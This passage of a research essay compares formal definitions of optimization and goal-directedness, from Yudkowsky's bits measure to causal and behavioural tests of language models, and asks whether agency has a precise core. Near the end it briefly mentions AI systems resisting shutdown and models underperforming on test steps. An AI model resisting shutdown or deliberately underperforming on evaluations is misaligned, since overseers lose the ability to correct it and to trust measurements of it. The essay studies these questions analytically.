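| Garrabrant | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Gain in average utility ÷ range of utilities | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's measure ranks B first and A last, below doing nothing. Doing nothing gets a positive score because chance sometimes produces a good outcome, and the measure subtracts nothing for a bad one.

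This ranking is defensible if we know only the order of the outcomes. With utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the order is the same, but B now has the higher average utility, 2 compared with 1. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same scores in both cases because it doesn't take into account how far apart the utilities are.

The share-of-utility version uses that information and still scores B higher than A. It also depends on outcomes that can't happen. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, A's score rises from 0 to 0.58 and B's from 0.40 to 0.79. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the measure for this kind of sensitivity, but it says a terrible impossible outcome would push scores towards zero, when in fact they move towards the scores from Yudkowsky's measure.

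### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

Claude Shannon arrived at entropy by listing properties that a measure of information should have and proving that only one formula has them. In August 2023 a follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried the same for optimization, with six requirements:

1. **Continuity.** A slight change in the baseline, the action's results or the utilities changes the score only slightly.
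2. **Scaling.** Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. **Translation.** Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either. Alex Altair's tentative measure, the gain in average utility divided by the size of the baseline's average, fails here. It gives action A 0.29 with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, but 0.20 with 1, 4 and 5.
4. **Zero.** An action that leaves average utility where it was scores zero.
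5. **Monotonicity.** An action with a higher average utility always scores higher.
6. **Averaging.** If a coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores, and likewise for other odds.

Each seems reasonable alone. Together, they allow only measures of the form

OP = k × (average utility with the action − average utility of the baseline)

where *k* is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utilities but not on the action. The argument has four steps:

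1. By the averaging requirement, an action's score is the average of some fixed scores for the individual outcomes.
2. By monotonicity, those outcome scores put all possible gambles in the same order as the utilities do.
3. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions which order all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. So the outcome scores are just the utilities on another scale.
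4. The zero requirement fixes the zero of that scale, because the baseline must average out to nothing.

The scaling requirement then means that *k* must halve when the utilities double. Dividing by the range of utilities does this and gives the last row of the table. Nothing is wrong with that number, but it adds no information beyond the utilities themselves. The follow-up also aims for a measure that is "interesting", in the way that entropy is interesting compared with a list of probabilities, and this one isn't. A cleverly chosen *k* might still contain something new, so the theorem narrows the search for an interesting measure but doesn't rule one out.

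Garrabrant's proposal satisfies the first five requirements but not averaging. If a coin decides between action A and doing nothing, averaging their scores would give 0.07 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 0.03. An action's score is therefore not an average over outcomes, and one can't say how much optimization a particular outcome represents. In Shannon's terms, this is like having the entropy of a source without the information in each symbol. The measure also gives an infinite score to any action that guarantees the best outcome, since a code designed for an outcome that is certain can't record any other, whereas Yudkowsky's measure never exceeds 1.58 bits when there are three outcomes.

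In the comments, one reader doubted the zero and monotonicity requirements. Suppose someone who wants as much money as possible can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is harder to pull off. One of the post's authors agreed that measuring difficulty was very reasonable, but replied that we might only want to credit useful optimization. They seem to me to be using "optimization" for two different concepts, much as complexity research uses "complexity" for both difficulty of description and difficulty of creation.

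Another commenter thought that utility functions already capture one part of the subject and that optimization is something else, the movement of a system's state up an ordering. Altair takes a similar view. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, reduces a loss without comparing gambles, so it needs an ordering but no utilities. If this view of optimization is right, it matters less that Yudkowsky's measure ignores utilities.

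### Where the baseline comes from

Several readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that all of these measures take the baseline as given. One argued that finding the right baseline is the whole problem. Picking up a bottle of water is easy if it is on the table and extremely hard if it first has to be assembled from a hot, uniform soup of atoms. A measure can score these two cases differently only if its baseline already reflects how hard each one is, which is roughly what the measure was supposed to quantify.

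The same reader imagined two buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns far more optimization power to one press than to the other. Another reader worried that someone who knew exactly how a system worked would never be surprised by its results, and so would never find optimization. Altair replied that the baseline is meant to be what one would expect if there were no optimizer, regardless of what one actually believes.

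That reply leads to a further difficulty. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you'll arrive, but not which turns your friend will take. For the baseline, you have to imagine the car turning at random, which means removing your friend's intentions from your picture of the world while leaving the roads, the car and the traffic unchanged. How to do this is fairly clear with a driver, but in general you would first need to know which part of the world is the agent. So you can use the measure to test a suspected agent, but not to find one.

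### Convergence to a target

Alex Flint's 2020 definition needs no baseline. An optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. In symbols, if φₜ(s) is the state that *s* has turned into after time *t*, then

φₜ(s) ∈ T for every s in B, once t is large enough

where *B* is the basin and *T* the target, and the same must hold after any disturbance in a given range. What goes in is a system's dynamics with a proposed basin and target, and what comes out is a yes or no. Flint adds robustness as a matter of degree, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be.

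This definition excludes the bottle cap, because water spilled on the table doesn't return to the bottle. A growing tree counts as an optimizing system. So does a person building a house, if the system includes the tools and bricks, but the definition doesn't identify which part is the agent.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also meets Flint's definition. It returns to the bottom after a push, but not if someone builds a wall in its way. Flint accepts this and treats the ball as an optimizing system with little robustness. That is reasonable for optimization, but anyone who wants to distinguish a dog from a ball would have to specify which disturbances count, which the definition doesn't do.

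### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it will do, a strategy called the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. It takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

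Here M_d is the average probability of the recorded outputs if the system is a "device", which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. M_g is the average probability if it is an agent, which has a utility function and takes the best action according to that function, apart from random mistakes. M_d averages over possible rules and M_g over possible utility functions, with some weighted more than others. Before the outputs are considered, the system is assumed equally likely to be a device or an agent.

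The comparison depends on which description is simpler. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

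Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal had to be one of the balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, a device could follow any of more than 10¹⁴ rules.

The formulas are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight up a corridor to the red balloon, and each step is the single best move toward that goal. For the agent hypothesis, multiply 1/4 for picking the right balloon by 1/11 for making no mistakes in ten steps when the mistake rate is unknown, which gives 1/44. For the device hypothesis, the figure is 1/286 for doing the same thing ten times in one situation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87%.

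Now suppose the triangle moves in a small square for 40 steps, with every balloon lying diagonally across the grid. If it is a device, it repeats the same action ten times in each of four situations, which has a probability of (1/286)⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁰. If it is an agent, half of its steps are mistakes, and the probability is around 10⁻²⁵. The triangle is therefore almost certainly a device. In the experiments, following walls and going in circles came out as device behaviour, and heading for a balloon came out as agent behaviour, even if the triangle switched goals once on the way. Random movement fitted neither description well.

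These results depend on the choice of four sensible goals. If any utility function is allowed, one of them rewards exactly the steps the system took. The usual remedy is to give long descriptions less weight, but then the outcome depends on how one weighs goals against devices. For example, Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices that take long to compute. This penalty would not count the planning that agents do, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), with no particular reason for the factor of two.

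Random mistakes are also a poor model of real ones. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but makes mistakes that have little to do with chance.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* keeps Dennett's idea but returns an amount instead of a probability. It compares a system's behaviour with that of imaginary agents that share a goal and have every possible level of skill. At each level, the imaginary agent is as random as it can be while still achieving that much. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to

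exp(β × average utility of d in s)

where β is zero for random behaviour and infinite for perfect behaviour. The goal-directedness of a policy π, meaning a rule that says how likely each action is in each situation, is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n))]

where π_β is the imaginary agent, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all decisions. So the measure is how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

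The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, at equal odds. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β makes the imaginary agent do the same. With logarithms to base 2, its predictions cost 0.72 bits on average, against one bit for guessing, so the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores one bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms and gives 0.19 and 0.69.)

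The measure doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the utilities. It is zero for random behaviour and for any goal that the system can't affect. It is highest when the system always takes either the single best action or the single worst one, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is just as goal-directed towards cheese as one that reliably seeks it. The paper's justification is that neither behaviour is likely to be an accident, and it notes that one could add a minus sign to distinguish them.

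If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The experiments measured both this and the score for the true goal in Cliff World, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. The optimal policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 for the true goal. When the goal region grew to two, three and four squares, the score for the true goal was 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, while the highest score over the class stayed between 32 and 36. The score for the true goal mostly falls because doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The highest score over the class stays high because the policy heads for the nearest goal squares, as it would if they were the only goal squares.

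Another experiment made some of the moves random. With 10% random moves, the true goal scored only 2.4, compared with 26.1 for the best goal in the class. The steep drop probably occurs because the imaginary agents rarely make serious mistakes, while random moves are as common near a cliff as anywhere else. The agents of Orseau and colleagues make exactly this kind of random mistake, so their method should easily recognise such a policy as an agent. The two definitions share a philosophy and an approach, but they disagree about how goal-directed an agent is when it occasionally moves at random.

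The choice of variables matters even more. A mouse that always goes left scores zero when the variable is cheese but a full bit when it is the mouse's position. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model against the text it produces. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it pursues something the chosen variables leave out. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the world. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

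### What a system would do if its actions had other effects

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. To test this, one draws a causal diagram with two kinds of variable. Some describe what happens, such as which way a mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. Others, called mechanism variables, describe how things work, such as where the cheese usually is, how slippery the floor is, and what policy the mouse follows.

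One then changes a mechanism and checks whether the policy changes with it. Roughly, variable *D* is a decision made for the sake of *U* if

π_D under do(M_U = m) ≠ π_D under do(M_U = m′)

for some settings *m* and *m′*. Here M_U is the mechanism that determines *U*, π_D is the policy behind *D*, and "do" means setting the mechanism from outside. The difference has to remain when *U* no longer affects anything else, which separates what the system wants for itself from what it wants as a means. The result is a diagram that marks decisions and goals, with no number attached.

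This definition handles the boulder and the dog well. Moving the food bowl changes the dog's route, if the dog has a chance to find out, but changing what lies at the bottom of the hill doesn't affect how the boulder rolls. Oddly, the definition also counts an AI's training process as an agent but generally not the trained network, because once training ends and the network's policy is frozen, it no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do.

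*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a later paper that shares two authors with this work, raises another problem. The same mouse can be described with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only when they are included. Whoever draws the diagram decides what counts as a mechanism. But the paper also concedes that looking at changed circumstances may help separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour seen so far.

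### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask which goal a system has. They ask whether its policy looks like one that somebody would get by optimising for a goal at all. The score is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The numerator is the probability of getting the policy by assigning random rewards to everything that can happen and taking a policy that is optimal for them. The denominator is the probability of getting it by picking actions at random. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. If one of them is optimal for 1 in 10,000 random reward functions, it scores about 105.

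Nobody can count all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability *c* that a policy came from a reward function, then G = c/(1 − c). A variant rewards only a few events, which should favour policies that plan far ahead.

The first test used 10,000 small artificial worlds. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies made for rewards tended to keep moving and to keep many states within reach. But in less structured worlds, where actions led to random states, almost every policy was optimal for about the same number of reward functions, so there was no difference to detect.

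In a simulated taxi game, the classifiers sorted the training policies well but gave puzzling results on new ones. Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the real game and, in half the places where the taxi would stay put, replaced its action with one that moved it. The classifiers scored the altered policies higher than the originals. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive.

They also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, using the error on every token (a word or part of one) for some copies and on a single random token for others. A classifier distinguished the two groups by their internal activity, even for models trained on another set of problems, and placed models trained on ten tokens between them. The training method therefore detectably affects a model's internal activity. Interpreting this effect as goal-directedness requires assuming that training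 on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, which the experiment didn't test.

The definition also gives a very different result from maximum entropy goal-directedness for the mouse. If each move in each situation gets its own random reward, all four fixed policies (towards the cheese, away from it, always left, always right) are equally likely to be optimal. Each scores 1, the same as a policy picked at random. The measure can detect goal-directedness only when actions have later consequences.

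Xu and Rivera compare their score with an earlier one by Vanessa Kosoy, which uses algorithmic complexity, written *K*:

g(π) = max over u, M of [min K(π′) − K(u, M)]

where *u* is a utility function, *M* is a universal computer that stands for the agent's beliefs, and π′ ranges over policies that do at least as well as π by those beliefs. A system scores highly if its goal is short to state but any policy that serves the goal equally well is long. The score is uncomputable, like algorithmic complexity itself. It also ignores running time, so a short program that finds good actions by an impossibly long search can lower the score of a practical system.

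### Separating effort from ability

A weak system that tries hard may achieve less than a strong one that doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mix up the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is how well the system does on average, R₀ is how well random actions would do, and R_c is how well the system would do if it used its abilities fully. A system that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if its results are poor.

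The hard part is estimating R_c, the return a system would get if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used tasks made of separate steps, tested the system on each step alone, and simulated the return it would get if it did every step that well. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is off by about 10%, but the model can measure any number of times. With four blocks to choose from, random choices give an average height of 15 cm and perfect choices give 17 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 16.8 cm and it actually averages 16.2 cm, its score is its improvement over random choice divided by the improvement its skill would allow, or (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

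They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 3, 4 and 5 blocks, with 30 runs for each setting. The other main tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height on paper, to build those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do all of it without being told the heights.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was excellent at building towers when that was the whole task, but it did no better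 than the others on the full task, which lowered its goal-directedness score.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Longer conversations didn't explain most of the shortfall in the Gemini models, the only ones checked for this.

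This is better evidence of a stable property than the other definitions have, but every task involved stacking blocks. The method also assumes that models use their full ability on the small steps. A model that underperforms on those steps too would seem less able than it is, and so more goal-directed. The score also doesn't cover goals that a model has from its training. A model that learned to keep its answers short may be pursuing that goal very effectively when it stops measuring the blocks.

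In the mouse example, this definition and maximum entropy goal-directedness can rank the same two mice differently. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell, which points to the cheese 80% of the time, and always follows it. Another has a perfect sense of smell but goes the right way only 90% of the time. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the first mouse a score of 1 and the second 0.8, while maximum entropy goal-directedness gives them 0.28 and 0.53 bits. If we add what the mouse smells to the causal model, however, the first mouse's behaviour becomes perfectly predictable and its maximum entropy score rises to one bit, putting it ahead of the second.

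For mice that could always find the cheese if they tried, the scores are:

| Mouse | Yudkowsky (bits) | Garrabrant (bits) | Maximum entropy (bits) | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Always goes left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

All four measures give the first mouse the top score, but they differ on whether the last mouse is perfectly goal-directed, perfectly misdirected or not optimizing.

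### Proposals from 2026

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats the definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem. It compares two traditions, one that describes a goal as a utility function over possible histories and another that describes it as a probability distribution that the system tries to make the world match. Wentworth's conversion of utilities into probabilities links the two once a unit of utility is fixed. In the meantime, the paper points to a proxy, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which an AI system still succeeds about half the time. This proxy measures ability, which Everitt and colleagues were trying to separate from goal-directedness.

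Chiappetta and Mahari started instead from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their test as rating a system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. For purpose, a system that only reacts gets level 0, one that can restate a goal but is easily led away from it gets level 1, and one that keeps to a goal within a single context gets level 2. The levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk. A rubric like this is easier to apply to a commercial product than a causal diagram is, but test writers have to decide what counts as being easily led away.

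Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. To test its behaviour, they had it navigate 300 grids of different sizes, with ten attempts at each, and compared every step with the best one. The model did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the appearance of particular grids.

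They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards the key. In a harder maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Compared with the same maze without a key, the share of correct steps rose slightly, from 74.3% to 76.0%, but the share of successful attempts fell from 75.5% to 71.4%. Even with two scores this simple, whether the key did any harm depends on which one is used.

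Behaviour alone can't show whether the model had the key as a goal or misrepresented its purpose, so Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to decode the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A wrong step can therefore be sensible given an inaccurate map, but comparing the model's moves with the best route would still count that step against its goal-directedness.

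## What the complexity record predicts for defining agency in AI

Research on complexity is decades older than research on goal-directedness, and its history suggests five predictions about the newer field. Definitions will fall into groups according to the question they answer. Theorems will connect definitions within a group more often than across groups. Every definition will leave somebody a choice to make. Most practical applications will use proxies built for a particular task, and no single number will serve every purpose. Most definitions of goal-directedness are already public, so a good match deserves only modest credit, because fitting known facts is easier than predicting unknown ones.

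### Groups of definitions and the theorems between them

The definitions do cover different things. Yudkowsky and Garrabrant score outcomes, while Orseau and colleagues and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* score how well a goal accounts for behaviour. Kenton and colleagues look at how a system would respond to changes, and Everitt and colleagues look at how fully it uses its abilities. These differences explain some of the disagreements. For example, Garrabrant's measure and maximum entropy goal-directedness give opposite scores to the mouse that reliably avoids cheese.

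The grouping is real but looser than one would like, because definitions that answer the same question also disagree. Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's measures ranked the same two actions in opposite orders. Orseau and colleagues' method should easily recognise an agent that makes one move in ten at random, but that agent's maximum entropy score collapses.

Some of the field's terms are also ambiguous. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), an online essay about the mathematical study of agents, reports several meanings of "coherence". One is how well a single fixed utility function explains a system's behaviour, and another is how rarely the system undermines itself. A person who saves all week and gambles the savings away every weekend is incoherent in the second sense, although some utility function rewards exactly that routine. The essay also reports a suggestion to work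 out which meanings are equivalent, which are only correlated, and which increase as systems become more capable. Knowing this would be useful before arguing about whether capable AI systems will be coherent.

Theorems connect a few of the definitions. Garrabrant's measure looks for the smallest divergence between the baseline and a distribution that does as well on average. Suppose we swap the two distributions in the divergence, and require every outcome to be at least as good as *x* instead of looking at the average. The closest distribution then keeps the baseline's proportions among those outcomes and drops the rest. Its divergence from the baseline is

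−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

which is Yudkowsky's score. For the second-best of eight outcomes, the two best ones go from a probability of 1/8 each to 1/2 each, which gives two bits, as before.

There is a closer link between utility functions and goal distributions, the two traditions that *Math for AI safety* compares. An agent whose goal is a probability distribution *g* over what it would like to observe chooses the policy with the lowest value of

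Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

where *xₜ* is what the agent observes at time *t*, *zₜ* is the hidden state of the world, and I is mutual information. If we define the utility of an observation as log g(xₜ), minimising the first sum is the same as maximising expected utility. The other sum values learning for its own sake. With logarithms to base 2, this agent would give up as much as one bit of utility to look at a flipped coin that has no bearing on anything else, and a utility maximiser would give up nothing. We therefore know exactly how the two descriptions differ, as we do with statistical complexity and excess entropy.

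Some theorems also connect an agent's competence to its beliefs. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. An agent that coped with every such rewiring would need to keep track of what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this. If an agent knows which change someone has made to its surroundings, and does nearly as well as possible after each one, its choices are almost always enough to reconstruct an approximately correct causal model of whatever affects its score.

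The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose that treatment B cures half of all patients, while treatment A works only on patients with a hidden condition. An experimenter varies how common the condition is and tells the agent. If the agent switches from B to A when 62.5% of patients have the condition, it is acting as if A cures 80% of patients who have it, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this with other changes recovers the rest of the model. The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the circumstances they depend on. Richens and Everitt, with David Abel, later proved a similar result for goals with many steps, where the error in the reconstructed model shrinks with the square root of the number of steps.

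These theorems are more useful than the complexity record would have led us to expect so early. But they don't show that two definitions of goal-directedness agree, and they assume we already know the agent's goal. There are still too few theorems to say whether most will stay within groups.

### What the observer has to choose

All the definitions in the last section leave something open, such as the baseline, the variables, or the disturbances that count. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue that no definition of agency can avoid this. They start from four conditions, based largely on 2009 work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and pursues that goal by adapting its actions to what it perceives. They call the commitments needed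 to check these conditions a reference frame, and argue that each commitment is arbitrary.

To illustrate the boundary problem, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the agent in a learning program that uses a neural network could be the whole program, including its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Nan Jiang showed that the best policy can depend on where one draws the boundary.

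A bird flapping its wings is acting, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. The causal method of Kenton and colleagues makes this distinction exact, but its result depends on which variables are in the causal diagram.

The most important condition here is having a goal. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees behaves perfectly if its goal is to call for 20 degrees. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any system. Excluding goals like these requires a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple or that help with prediction.

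Whether a system is adaptive also depends on which changes one counts. A program with a fixed rule for responding to each input adapts in the sense that its output changes with the input, but not in the sense of changing its rule. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh made much the same point in 1963, writing that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because all its conditions do, but this doesn't quite follow. If a rock fails one condition in some frames and a different one in the others, it isn't an agent in any of them. For two of the conditions, source of action and adaptation, they claim only that some systems get different answers in different frames, so the answer for the boulder, or for the dog, may still be the same in every reasonable frame. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and leave a formal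 definition of a frame, a proof, and a principle for choosing between frames to later work.

Agency could still have a precise core even if it depends on the observer's choices. A passenger walking forward at one metre per second on a train moving at 30 has a speed of one metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track, and we know exactly how to convert between the two. Algorithmic complexity depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. Kosoy's score for goal-directedness is a difference between two algorithmic complexities, so it also varies only up to a constant, although that constant could easily be larger than the score. For most of the other definitions, nobody has proved any limit on how much the observer's choices can matter.

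In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with behavioural measures, particularly maximum entropy goal-directedness. If a maze has no cheese, no route is better than another for reaching it, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. Behaviour also doesn't show whether a stone that can't move has a goal, or whether a mouse is collecting black holes if every path ends in one.

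These cases don't seem very damaging. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score of zero whenever a system can't affect the utility, which is sensible because the behaviour then provides no evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a maze, and that whether the black hole case counts depends on how one formalises it. But if every move leads to the same utility, the formula gives zero however one describes the moves. Even Rajcic and Søgaard regard these problems as technical and easy to fix.

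Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is much better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also be satisfied with eating the cheese tomorrow, or with legally owning it. An experiment can separate any two of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with an olive, but there is always a more detailed goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far. This is a strong reason to doubt that behaviour can ever identify one exact goal. It is a weaker objection to comparing a few goals written down in advance, which is how most of the measures work.

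Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. If each mouse watches the other, each one's choice depends on the other's, and the causal diagram contains a loop that the standard method can't handle. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Game theory can deal with such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that work in teams, but it isn't evidence that goal-directedness is subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

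The alternative is to look for goals inside the system. The objection is that different systems may store the same goal in completely different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. To test whether goals leave a recognisable trace, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

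I don't think this experiment supports their conclusion. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which was which. The difference is also especially hard to find in the weights, because one can often rearrange a network's internal units without changing what it does. Xu and Rivera classified networks by their internal activity instead, and this worked well, though what they detected may not have been goal-directedness.

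Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. They point to a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that track progress through a task without representing any particular goal. They would also let researchers keep using the existing measures as tools, provided they state their assumptions. This position is much milder than the title suggests and close to the one Céspedes and Fuentes took on effective complexity.

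### Proxies and separate scores

While the definitions remain unsettled, people measure success at tasks. *Math for AI safety* uses a proxy called the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. On a set of software tasks, it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about 16 hours in May 2026. No formal definition of agency has produced a result as easy to follow or as relevant to planning, but the time horizon measures only ability.

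Arghal and colleagues show how much several simple measurements can reveal. The model's share of correct steps fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. They also decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes came from a faulty map.

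However, some of these matches would occur with any inaccurate map, and the model's steps fitted the real grid better than the decoded map overall (about 87% against 82.5%). Changing the internal activity in a single layer did not change what the model did, at least at the positions where the map was readable. So the decoded map contains information about the maze, but it isn't clear that the model uses it to choose its steps.

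Researchers have so far tested nearly all the formal definitions on toy problems such as mazes and blocks. This fits the prediction about proxies, though it may only reflect how new the definitions are.

The prediction that no single number will be enough looks right for governance. *Defining AI Agents* divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, the complexity of goals, how well the system carries them out, resilience and adaptation, and then divides intentionality again. A regulator deciding whether a system needs supervision and an engineer looking for an unintended goal would probably use different parts of that list. But Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, as they would if all the scores reflected a single quantity. Four tasks that all involve blocks can't settle whether they do, so the comparison would be worth repeating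 on unrelated tasks.

### Testing goal-directedness for a precise core

Goal-directedness shows few of the signs of a precise core that computability and randomness share. Independent ideas have converged in one place, the conversion between utilities and goal distributions, and even that conversion doesn't account for the value of learning. The similarity between Orseau and colleagues' method and maximum entropy goal-directedness is weaker evidence of a core, because both started from Dennett's intentional stance. As far as I know, nobody has scored the same systems with all the leading definitions, which would be the most direct test of whether the definitions agree.

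Changing the numbers in a definition is an easy test, and the results for Orseau and colleagues' method are encouraging. Ten straight steps to the red balloon gave an 87% probability that the triangle was an agent. Naming one of four balloons takes two bits, so if we double the penalty for long descriptions, each goal's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/16 and the probability falls to 62%. After 20 steps, though, the two versions give 95% and 84%, and the gap keeps closing after that. The arbitrary size of the penalty matters less with more steps, just as the constant in algorithmic complexity matters less for longer strings. The two versions converge because they consider the same four goals, so this result doesn't help with deciding which goals to consider.

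The remaining problem is the choices a definition leaves open, which most definitions handle badly. A mouse that always goes left scores zero or a full bit of maximum entropy goal-directedness, depending on which variable is chosen. An obvious next step would be to score one system under all the reasonable variables, boundaries and baselines and report the range. If a dog scored high and a boulder low under all of them, disagreement over which to use would matter much less.

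People want to prove that a system with a low score is safe in some respect, for example that it won't resist being switched off. None of the measures discussed here comes with such a proof. Richens and Everitt's theorems have the right form, because they start from a condition on behaviour and derive another property expected of an agent. But that property is having an accurate model of the world, which doesn't make a system either safe or dangerous.

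### Where the comparison may fail

Goal-directedness is harder to define than complexity because a complexity measure only has to return a number, while a definition of goal-directedness should also name the goal. *Math for AI safety* points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A delivery drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a harmless goal and a bad map, or a harmful goal and a good map. Algorithmic complexity doesn't have this ambiguity because the string is the only thing to explain.

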